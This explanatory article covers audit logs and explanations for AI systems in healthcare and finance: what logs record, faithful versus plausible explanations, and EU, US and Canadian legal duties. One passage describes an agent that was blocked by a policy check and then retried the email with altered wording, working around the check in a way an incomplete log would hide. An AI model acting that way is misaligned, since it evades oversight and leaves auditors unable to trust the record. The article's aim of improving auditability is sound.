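# Audit logs and step-by-step explanation in healthcare and finance AI: what is recorded and what is lost

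## What is an audit log, and how does it differ from an explanation?

An audit log is a time-ordered record that a computer system automatically keeps of who or what did what, when, and to which data. An explanation is a claim about why the system produced a particular result. A bank can have complete logs of a decision without having a correct explanation of it. Hospitals, banks and insurers that use artificial intelligence need both, partly because the law requires some of each and partly because a patient or customer may question a decision months later.

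The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities", while an *audit trail* must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct the sequence of events behind an operation, from its start to its result. Reconstructing those events for an AI system takes more than logs, since the outcome may depend on who approved a new version of the model, which no program records by itself. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore includes approvals, waivers and version changes in the trail, alongside technical events.

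Audit trails began in accounting, where an auditor could use invoices, journals and ledgers to trace a figure back to a transaction. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) described computer audit trails as records that originally served billing and accounting, and proposed searching them for intruders and for staff who misused their access. Hospitals later used the audit logs of electronic patient records to look for security breaches, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. These logs now also serve as evidence in malpractice cases, as *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes.

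### A refused loan and an incomplete visit note

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She states her income on a form, and the bank's system fetches the rest from a credit bureau: her monthly debt payments, any missed payments, and the length of her credit history, which is 14 months. The system passes these values to a scoring model, which turns a fixed set of facts about a person into a number. The model returns 634. The bank lends at 640 and above, so a loan officer confirms the refusal and the bank sends her a letter.

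Suppose a man sees his doctor about tiredness. A recent blood test came back slightly abnormal, and near the end of the visit the doctor tells him to repeat it in six weeks. Software records and transcribes the conversation, then looks up relevant passages in the patient's chart (retrieval). It combines the transcript and chart passages with the hospital's instructions and a note template to form a prompt, which is everything a language model receives for one answer. From the prompt, the model writes a draft of the visit note one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The draft covers the tiredness and the examination but leaves out the repeat test. The doctor changes a few words and signs it. The staff work from the note, so nobody orders the test.

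The second case resembles one that Ojewale and colleagues imagine, in which a health system traces a cluster of delayed follow-ups to visits where an assistant had drafted the note. Such omissions do happen. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis checked 356 drafts from their own visits and found that 64 (18%) left out something they would have included. Most of these gaps were minor, but seven scored 4 or 5 on a potential harm scale from 0 to 5. One example at the top of the scale was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed but the draft did not mention. The physicians were volunteers and the visits took place in the summer of 2024, so the rate may not carry over to other hospitals or newer products. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy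 of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that all of them left something out at least once.

A clinical note, unlike a transcript, should leave out some of what people said. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, points out that deciding what a note can safely omit takes judgment. A missing sentence is therefore harder to recognise as an error in a note than in a transcript.

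Both cases run through the same steps, and the bank or the hospital could make a record at each.

| Step | Loan: what a record could hold | Visit note: what a record could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Each value, where it came from and when | The audio, the transcript, the chart passages |
| Model | The version of the scoring model | The version of the language model, the instructions, the template and the settings |
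| Output | The score and the cut-off | The draft before anyone edits it |
| Human sign-off | The officer's name and what was on the screen | The doctor's edits and the time of signing |
| Effect | The letter and the reason in it | The signed note and any orders that followed |

### Four questions

People who review a decision want to know what happened, who was responsible, whether the decision can be repeated, and why the model produced that output. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, uses slightly different categories. It separates "what happened" in a system from "how" the system reached a decision and "why", which refers to what the decision means to a user. Under either set of categories, someone can have a good answer to one question and no answer to another.

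Audit logs are most useful for establishing what happened. If a signed visit note omits an instruction to repeat a test, an investigator with a full record can compare the transcript with the unedited draft. Finding the instruction in the transcript but not in the draft shows that the speech recognition worked and the doctor did not delete it, so it was lost between the prompt and the draft. A hospital that keeps only the signed note cannot tell whether the speech recognition missed the instruction, the AI left it out of the draft, or the doctor deleted it.

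The level of detail matters as much as the number of entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a system queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Nobody can reconstruct the event from that record. If the bank's log showed only that a request went to the credit bureau, the applicant could not establish whether the bureau had sent the wrong figure.

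Responsibility is harder to establish. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* states that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed", but an investigator will still want to know whether the provider (the company that develops and supplies the system) had changed the model, and who at the deployer (here the hospital) had approved the template and the move from a small trial to general use. Ojewale and colleagues note that such facts are often scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that the trouble often starts outside the model, in the purpose someone chose for it or an assumption nobody checked, and that organisations fail to record these things simply because nobody thinks to. Even with a complete list of names, people must still judge who is to blame.

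Repeating a decision requires the same inputs, model version and settings. A scoring model will then normally return the same number. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a second draft from the same prompt might well include the blood test. Repeating a decision helps to check that the record is right, but it doesn't explain why the score was 634.

Neither log shows why the model produced its output. The loan log contains the applicant's income, debts, missed payments and credit history, followed by a score, but it doesn't show how much each fact contributed. The visit note may have left out the repeat test because the template had no heading for follow-up, because the notes used in training seldom mentioned repeat tests, or because the doctor's remark came in the middle of small talk and resembled it. The log is equally consistent with each of these explanations.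 Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal, writing that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". An investigator could look for the cause by experiment, for instance by adding a follow-up heading to the template, running the model many times and counting how often the test appears. A good record makes that experiment possible by preserving the starting conditions, but it can't replace the experiment.

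"Why" can also be a request for justification, which a record can supply. The applicant may be asking what entitles the bank to refuse her, and the answer is a rule (no loans below 640) and the person or committee that set it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes explaining how a decision arose from justifying it, and observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome but less often the rule that connected them. Brandes wants the record made when the decision is issued, because reasons written after a complaint may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish them from a rationalisation.

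### What there is to record in different systems

A scoring model is easy to log because its inputs fit in one row of a table. Each input has a name, so the applicant can dispute an entry ("I have never missed a payment"). An image classifier, which assigns a label such as "possible pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, is about as easy to log. The hospital saves the label, the model's version, and the image exactly as the model received it, after any cropping or resizing. But the input is a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel is a fact that anyone could dispute or offer as a reason.

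With a language model, even the input has to be reconstructed, because a prompt can run to many pages and its parts come from different places and change on different schedules. A hospital that stores the transcript but not the instructions, or the instructions but not the retrieved chart passages, has stored only part of what the model received. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before or alongside the answer. A stored chain of thought is evidence that the model wrote those words. Experiments are needed to find out whether the words reflect what led to the answer, even though they look like the explanation that other logs lack.

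Activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while producing an output, are closer to the computation itself. Language models, most modern image classifiers and some scoring models are neural networks. Deployed systems ordinarily discard activations. Keeping them would explain little on its own, because they have no labels that a doctor or a loan officer could read.

An agent is a language model that calls tools. It might search a database, send a message or order a blood test, so the record has to cover a sequence of actions. Nian and colleagues argue that the log should record actions that bear on some policy, such as a tool call, a file operation or an approval, and "not every latent model state". They also show how a list of actions can mislead. In their example, an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the log contains both events. It omits an earlier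 email that a policy check blocked, the agent's second attempt with altered wording, and the human approval of that attempt. Without these, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent worked around the check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may also show that a message was sent without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it.

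*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks for much more. Its guidance for developers of agents lists inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces", which include rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. The last item differs from the others because it concerns causation. Software can record that a document entered the prompt, but a log entry stating whether the document influenced the decision is already an explanation, and can be wrong in all the ways explanations can.

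### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual terms for those ways of being wrong come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be either one without the other.

A version of the loan model small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Let *d* be the percentage of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments, and let the score, whenever *d* is above 30, be

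score = 700 − 3 × (*d* − 30).

The applicant spends 52% of her income on debt, so she loses 66 points and scores 634. The bank tells her in a letter that her credit history is too short. She will probably believe this, because she has only 14 months of credit history and lenders care about its length. The log also lists the figure among the inputs. But the formula doesn't use credit history, so she would still score 634 with ten years of it. Reducing her debt payments to 50% of her income would have raised her score to 640 and got her the loan. The bank's explanation is plausible and the facts in it are true, but it is unfaithful to how her score was calculated.

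Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. If the formula also took off 10 points for a credit history under two years, the applicant would score 624, and the reason given in the letter would have lowered her score. But it would account for only 10 of the 76 points she lost, and a longer history alone would still have left her below the cut-off.

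The harm comes from acting on the explanation. The applicant waits a year for her history to lengthen, applies again with the same debts, and gets the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge relies on it and has no reason to doubt it.

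Language models may be especially prone to this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human preferences, which teaches a model to produce answers people rate highly, may work against faithful explanations, because raters can see whether an explanation is convincing but not whether it is true of the model. With the loan formula, anyone can change the credit history, recompute the score and see that the letter's reason is wrong. A large model's decision process can't be checked that directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers instead judge faithfulness by proxy tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

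## What must by law be recorded, and what must be explained?

Most laws on AI decisions treat record-keeping and explanation separately. A bank or hospital keeps records mainly so that a regulator can inspect its systems, and it gives explanations to the people its decisions affect. Someone who is refused a loan may therefore have a right to an explanation but not to see the log.

### Recording under the EU's AI Act

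The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, attaches its logging duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit assessment of individuals, pricing of life and health insurance, and triage of emergency patients. AI in products is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an assessment by an outside body. (The same goes for other products under the laws listed in Annex I.)

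The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the official wording of the main duty, which is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. All three purposes concern overseeing a system across many cases. A log could serve them by showing that refusals doubled in March, without preserving the debt figure behind one woman's refusal. The article also calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". One could argue that tracing a credit decision requires its inputs, but the article doesn't list them.

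Article 12 lists specific fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. They do not apply to a credit model, which has no reference database to search and no match to verify. Article 12 also does not require a record of a model's reasoning, so a bank could comply without storing a chain of thought, an activation, or a breakdown of the score.

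Article 12 concerns what a system can record. The duty to keep the automatic logs falls on the provider under Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and on the deployer under paragraph 6 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If a vendor runs a model on its own servers, the vendor may hold the prompts while its customer holds little more than a list of who logged in.

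Where EU financial services law already governs a financial institution's internal organisation, the institution must keep the logs as part of the documentation that this law requires. A bank therefore needs no separate AI archive, and the retention period for its other records matters more than the six months. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so both articles apply to it.

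Six months is short compared with other periods in the same Act. Providers must keep technical documentation, which describes how a system works and how they tested it, for ten years after the system goes on the market. Three years after a decision, a provider might therefore still have a description of the model's design but no record of the case. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has five years to act against infringements involving the systems it supervises. These include many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

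### When the EU duties begin

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

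Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act applies to a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is on the market by then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A bank that launches its scoring model in November 2027 could use it for years without a duty to log. It isn't clear whether refitting the model to new data each year would count as a significant design change. This matters a great deal for credit scoring, because lenders routinely refit their models. Systems intended for public authorities have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030.

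Medical device manufacturers may end up with lighter duties. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including logging, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The provision covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a hospital would still have to keep logs even if the manufacturer's duties were reduced.

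Note-drafting software is hard to classify under the AI Act. If it only transcribes and summarises, it may not be a medical device, and then the logging articles would not apply. If it forms part of a device, two new paragraphs in the Act could support opposite classifications. One says that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component, and the other says that AI whose failure would endanger health is one. A vendor would argue that the software saves doctors time, while a patient would argue that a faulty note can mean a needed blood test is never ordered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, with final ones due in 2027.

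The details of what to log will come largely from technical standards, which companies may follow to show that they comply. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), or prEN 18229-1, is the European draft on logging, which the standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May 2026. Its contents list follows the purposes in Article 12, with headings for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring after sale, and events that help the deployer to monitor operation. Remote biometric systems have a separate clause, with the four fields from the Act.

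The draft also has a heading for the continual reassessment of which events to log, so a provider would have to keep reviewing its list. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, which was itself still a final draft at that point. Neither document is specific to banks or hospitals, so a bank would still have to decide for itself whether to log a missed payment that the credit bureau reported wrongly.

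### Recording in American and Canadian finance

US bank supervisors now prescribe less than they did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, validate and govern their models, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

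The guidance would cover a typical loan model, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text or images) and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk management and governance must still cover these tools.

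The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners that calls the technology "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework's considerations include keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. That is close to the definition of an audit trail. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that examiners may weigh the ability to explain or trace outputs when judging how risky a use is. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive, with lists of what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

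An examiner's question can lead a bank to act even when no rule requires it to. A Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), describes three US regulators asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions. State examiners may ask for software inventories and records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update that the bank never noticed.

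The firmest recording duty in the American version of the loan example comes from a much older rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For 25 months after telling a consumer the outcome, a lender must keep her application, the recorded information it used to evaluate her, and the notice it sent. The credit report and the debt figure should count as information it used. The rule does not mention the model version, which is needed to recompute the score.

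Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker-dealer must keep the business communications it sends and receives for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Since 2023 it has been allowed to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or in a system whose audit trail allows the original to be recreated after a change. If no rule sets a period for a record that a firm must keep, FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, requires the firm to keep it for six years.

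Whether these rules cover a document depends on its purpose, not on whether AI was involved. If an assistant writes a summary of a client meeting and the adviser emails it to the client, the email is a business communication like any other. It is less clear whether the rules cover a summary that stays in the adviser's files, or a prompt that the adviser typed while preparing for the meeting. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used, but it does not make this a new rule. A cautious firm will keep everything, though this gives its clients somewhat less privacy.

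OSFI, which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, has taken a broader approach than the American agencies. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, includes AI and machine learning in model risk management. Under the guideline, OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models. An inventory can show which model was in use on a given day, but not what the model did with a particular application.

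### Recording in American hospitals

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic patient data. The rule doesn't list which events to record, and a hospital can satisfy it with a record of who opened which chart and when. They must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years. Whether this includes the logs is open to argument, since the retention requirement doesn't mention them.

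Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires participating hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and each entry must be dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible. In the example of the missing blood test, these rules would preserve the signed note and probably a record that the doctor had opened the chart. They do not mention the audio, the prompt or the unedited draft, so a hospital that wants to keep those has to arrange it, usually in its contract with the vendor.

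### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Regulation B is also the main American rule on explanations, and it applies whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

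The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must relate only to factors in that system. The letter about credit history breaks this rule, even though it sounds sensible, because the bank's formula did not use credit history. The commentary also forbids leaving out a principal reason. If the formula had used credit history, and the applicant had lost 10 points for a short history and 66 for her debts, a letter that mentioned only her history would still be unlawful.

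Regulation B thus requires an explanation to be faithful but not detailed. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the regulation's sample phrases, would be enough, even though it doesn't tell the applicant how far she had to reduce her debts to get the loan. The regulation also doesn't prescribe a way to check that a reason is right. The commentary accepts more than one method of selecting reasons from a score, and different methods can select different reasons.

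The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied it to AI in two circulars. In 2022, the bureau stated that a lender could not excuse a vague reason by arguing that its algorithm was too complex to understand. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from the sample list when that phrase did not reflect the actual reason. Circulars are guidance, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the regulation and its commentary require them. Without such guidance, however, lenders lose notice of how strictly the bureau will read the rule.

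A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit bureau's report to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

### Reasons for a refused loan in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates automated decisions under narrower conditions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Article 15 entitles a person who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that a human involved in the decision must have the authority and competence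 to change the outcome. A bank would therefore have a weak case for claiming that a human decided if its loan officer confirmed every refusal for a score below 640.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole by ruling that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". SCHUFA, a German agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused, and it argued that only the lender had made a decision. Had the court agreed, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender, which would have owed her one, would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

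In February 2025 the court decided what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the contested information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

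That suggestion would give the loan applicant a more useful letter than Regulation B does, because the applicant would learn that the bank would have lent with debt payments at 50% of income. But when a formula has hundreds of variables rather than one, there are many such statements, and a lender could pick one that is true but impractical, or one that draws attention away from a factor it would rather not discuss. The court did not say how to choose among them.

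The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, fills part of the gap that Article 22 leaves. Its protections apply when a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid them by having a person sign off on the decision. The consumer may ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and request a review by a person. The lender must also tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing and that she has these rights. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Her exact rights depend on the national law where she lives, and the directive does not cover mortgages.

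Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little in consumer credit. It could matter more in health insurance, which the credit directive does not cover.

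Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is hard to see how a right that depends on that classification could work before then. The exemption for older systems is a further obstacle, because it releases their operators from the whole Act, not only from the logging duties. On that reading, a person refused by a bank today has no usable claim under Article 86, and will have none until the bank significantly changes its model or adopts a new one. A court might read the provisions more generously. From December 2027, deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when such a system helped to decide their case. Few people would otherwise know to ask for an explanation.

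### Reasons for a clinical recommendation

Patients have fewer such rights. Article 86 doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so it gives a patient no right to an explanation when a device misreads her scan. The GDPR right to information about an automated decision rarely helps either, because a doctor normally makes the decision. The missing blood test is even harder to fit into any of these laws, because nobody made a decision about it that they could explain.

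American rules concentrate on what the clinician can see. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. In guidance on these conditions revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the maker describe in plain language the software's purpose, its inputs, how its algorithm works, and how well it performed in testing. There is no general duty to explain, because a company that prefers opaque software can seek the FDA's authorisation for it as a device. Software that only drafts a note makes no recommendation about diagnosis or treatment, so there is nothing to review under this condition.

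A clinician may also learn about a model from the patient-record software. Since 1 January 2025, US certification rules have required developers to let users see "source attributes" for predictive tools that come with certified software. These are facts about a tool's intended use, training data, testing and upkeep. A doctor might learn from them that a sepsis model performed poorly in older patients, but not why it gave a particular patient a high score. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to remove the requirement, as part of a plan to cut more than half of the certification programme's criteria.

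Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of US health insurer have had to give a specific reason when they refuse to approve a treatment in advance, whether or not they used AI to decide. The rule does not cover drugs.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who bears it | What they keep or tell | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | A system able to log events automatically | Lifetime of the system | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
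| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | The logs under their control | At least six months; financial institutions keep them with their other records | Same dates |
| Regulation B, records | US lender | Application, information used, notice | 25 months for consumer credit | In force |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | US banks | No fixed list | None | Unenforceable guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI |
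| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business communications | Three years | In force |
| HIPAA audit controls | US hospitals, insurers, contractors | Activity in systems with patient data | Six years for required documentation; logs not named | In force |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian banks and insurers | Inventory of models | No fixed period for logs | From 1 May 2027 |
| Regulation B, reasons | US lender | Specific principal reasons | Notice within 30 days of a completed application | In force |
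| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Lender or credit agency | Procedure and principles actually applied | On request | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive | EU lender | Explanation and human review | On request | Due to apply through national law from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Role of the AI, main elements of the decision | On request | From 2 August 2026; doubtful effect before December 2027 |
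| FDA guidance on decision support | Maker that wants to avoid device regulation | Basis of each recommendation | At the time of use | Guidance, revised January 2026 |
| Source attributes | Developer of certified US record software | Purpose, training data and testing of a tool | While the tool is supplied | Began 1 January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |

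## What do these systems record in practice?

Few laws list the fields that a log must contain, so what a bank or hospital records depends mostly on its software's default settings and its contracts with vendors. By default, the software usually records the time of each request and the model used, but not the input or output text.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how complete the logs in hospitals and banks are. The available evidence consists of technical conventions, product documentation and published policies, which show what software records by default. A particular hospital or bank may keep much more than that, or may never have switched logging on.

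### One request, step by step

*Telemetry* is the data that a running program sends out about its own work. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for telemetry so that tools from different companies can read it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to language models. Each call produces a *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end time. Most fields in a span are required or recommended, and software that follows the conventions fills them in when it has the information. Other fields are opt-in and stay empty until someone turns them on.

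The table follows the visit note from the doctor's request to the signature.

| What an investigator might want | OpenTelemetry field | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor and the patient | None among the AI fields | Left to the hospital's own software |
| The time | Start and end of the span | Recorded |
| The model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Recorded |
| The settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` and others | Recorded |
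| The hospital's instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Not recorded |
| The transcript and the rest of the prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Not recorded |
| The chart search and its results | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Not recorded |
| Which tools the model called | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recorded |
| What went to each tool and came back | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Not recorded |
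| The length of the prompt and draft | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recorded |
| The draft | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Not recorded |
| The doctor's edits, the signature, any orders | None among the AI fields | Left to the patient-record system |

The log has two fields for the model because a hospital may request a model by a general name and get an answer from a specific dated version. A hospital that logs only the requested name can't tell when the provider switched versions.

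OpenTelemetry leaves out the text by default because it is sensitive and often large. Recording it can raise storage costs and trigger privacy rules, and a hospital may not want the engineers who monitor its servers to read what patients said. A developer can choose to put the text in the span itself, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing or for storage that already complies with privacy rules. The developer can also store the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this second option for live systems with sensitive data, but it has not yet defined a common format for the reference, so each vendor has to invent one.

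Even with the opt-in fields turned on, the log may have gaps. Under the conventions, the record of a retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, so software can comply without storing the text. If someone corrects the patient's chart a week later, the identifier may lead to the corrected passage instead of the one the model received.

Engineers also often keep telemetry for only a sample of requests, since a tenth of the traffic is enough to show that a server is slow. The conventions allow for this and list the fields that software needs early to decide which spans to keep. But a patient safety office needs the record of one particular visit, which the sample may not include.

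The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Capturing content was still opt-in. Field names have changed too. The old `gen_ai.system` is now `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry specified that existing software should keep using the older names unless a user chose otherwise. An archive covering several years may therefore contain both old and new names. One of the newer fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* records how many tokens a model used for reasoning, so a log can show how long a chain of thought was even when the provider withholds the text.

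### Microsoft Copilot: the log and the mailbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. If an organisation has auditing enabled, Copilot's activity is logged without further setup, and the entries include more about sources than the OpenTelemetry defaults do. According to Microsoft's documentation, an entry records the user, the time, the application, and the model's name and version. It also lists the files, emails and sites that Copilot accessed, with each file's name and address, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether a policy blocked the attempt. The prompt and the response appear only as identification numbers, with a flag showing which is which.

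davidrobbins (2026), in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, confirms that audit logs "do not include the actual prompt or response text". Microsoft keeps the text in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Microsoft did not design the folder for users or administrators to open directly, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery, a set of tools for finding documents for investigations and lawsuits.

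An organisation that preserves a mailbox for a court case could still lose some Copilot data. Copilot Pages, which are documents that the assistant writes and the user can edit, are stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. A legal hold on a mailbox, which stops anyone from permanently deleting its contents, doesn't cover them. Copilot's "memories" of a user are stored as entries among the user's contacts, and neither legal holds nor retention policies apply to them.

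Suppose the loan officer asked Copilot to summarise the applicant's file before confirming the refusal. The log would show the time of the request and that Copilot had read the file. To find out what the summary said about her debts, the bank would have to search the officer's mailbox. A search for her name would miss a summary that called her "the applicant". As davidrobbins explains, investigators can avoid this with an option that adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match.

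Microsoft deliberately keeps the text of prompts out of the Copilot audit log. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* compares this to email audit logs, which omit the subject line and body. If the log contained every prompt, any administrator with access to it could read confidential material, and so could an attacker who took over an administrator's account.

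This design is reasonable, but it can surprise a firm that thinks it has a full record. *Control 1.7*, judeper's unofficial troubleshooting guide for financial firms, starts its list of critical failures with an auditor who wants the prompts and responses when the firm has only the metadata. The second failure is a firm that paid to keep its audit log for ten years and assumed that this satisfied the SEC's storage rule. The guide doesn't show how often either happens.

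### What hospitals keep

A patient-record system logs each access to a chart. An entry normally contains the user, the patient, the time, the part of the chart, and whether the user viewed, changed or printed it. Hospitals use these logs to catch staff who look up neighbours or celebrities. In the case of the missing blood test, the log would show that the doctor opened the draft and signed it, but not whether the doctor read it to the end.

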